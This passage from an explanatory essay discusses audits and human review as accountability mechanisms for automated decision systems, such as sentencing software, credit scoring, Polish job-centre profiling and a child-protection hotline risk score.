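Audits can reveal patterns of mistakes that no individual would notice, but they produce accountability only if someone has to carry them out and someone can act on the results. Rost contrasts US sentencing software with medical devices. No national body monitors the sentencing tools, and no system exists for reporting or investigating their errors. Device manufacturers have to report problems to the Food and Drug Administration, which records them in a database and can order changes or recalls. The agency also has a procedure for devices that will change after release, which requires the manufacturer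 to describe the planned changes beforehand. This deals with part of Matthias's problem, because the regulator can decide in advance how far a device may change without new approval.

Rost judges accountability for these devices to be strong, but most of them do one narrow task with a fixed algorithm, and the agency had not authorised any generative AI devices by early 2025. An audit also describes groups better than individuals. It might show that a bank wrongly refuses 18% of qualified applicants from one district without showing whether the bank wrongly refused a particular applicant from that district.

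### How well human review works

Lawmakers often rely on human review to protect people from opaque systems. Both the GDPR and the AI Act call for it, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He warned that the policies could make faulty systems look legitimate. In the experiments on explanations described earlier, people also often accepted wrong advice even when they had the means to question it.

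Reviewers may also rarely overrule the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the category, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases. This low figure suggests that an unemployed person could expect little from the review, though it doesn't prove that the review failed, because staff would also rarely intervene if the program were nearly always right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

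A study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to overrule the score.

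The hotline staff had their own information, which many reviewers lack. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so a score that didn't fit the rest of the case stood out. A bank clerk who sees only a score of 7 and a threshold of 10 has nothing to compare them with. Reviewers also need time, and someone who must review 100 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

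Companies can also use a human reviewer to avoid their legal duties. The GDPR's strictest rules cover decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender may be tempted to have an employee approve every result without checking it properly. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder when the score comes from an outside agency, because calculating the score can itself count as the decision.

A more demanding form of review is to make the decision again. When an applicant objects, a loan officer who hasn't seen the score could examine her file, talk to her and decide. An officer who also refuses the loan has to give reasons, and a superior or a court can hold the officer to them. The applicant may never learn why the model turned her down, but she gets a decision that somebody can defend. If the bank refuses 2,000 people a year and 200 of them object, reviews lasting an hour each would take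 one officer about five weeks. A later review can't help the shopkeeper who has already sold her shop, so in her case the second look would have to come before the nurse gave her the result.
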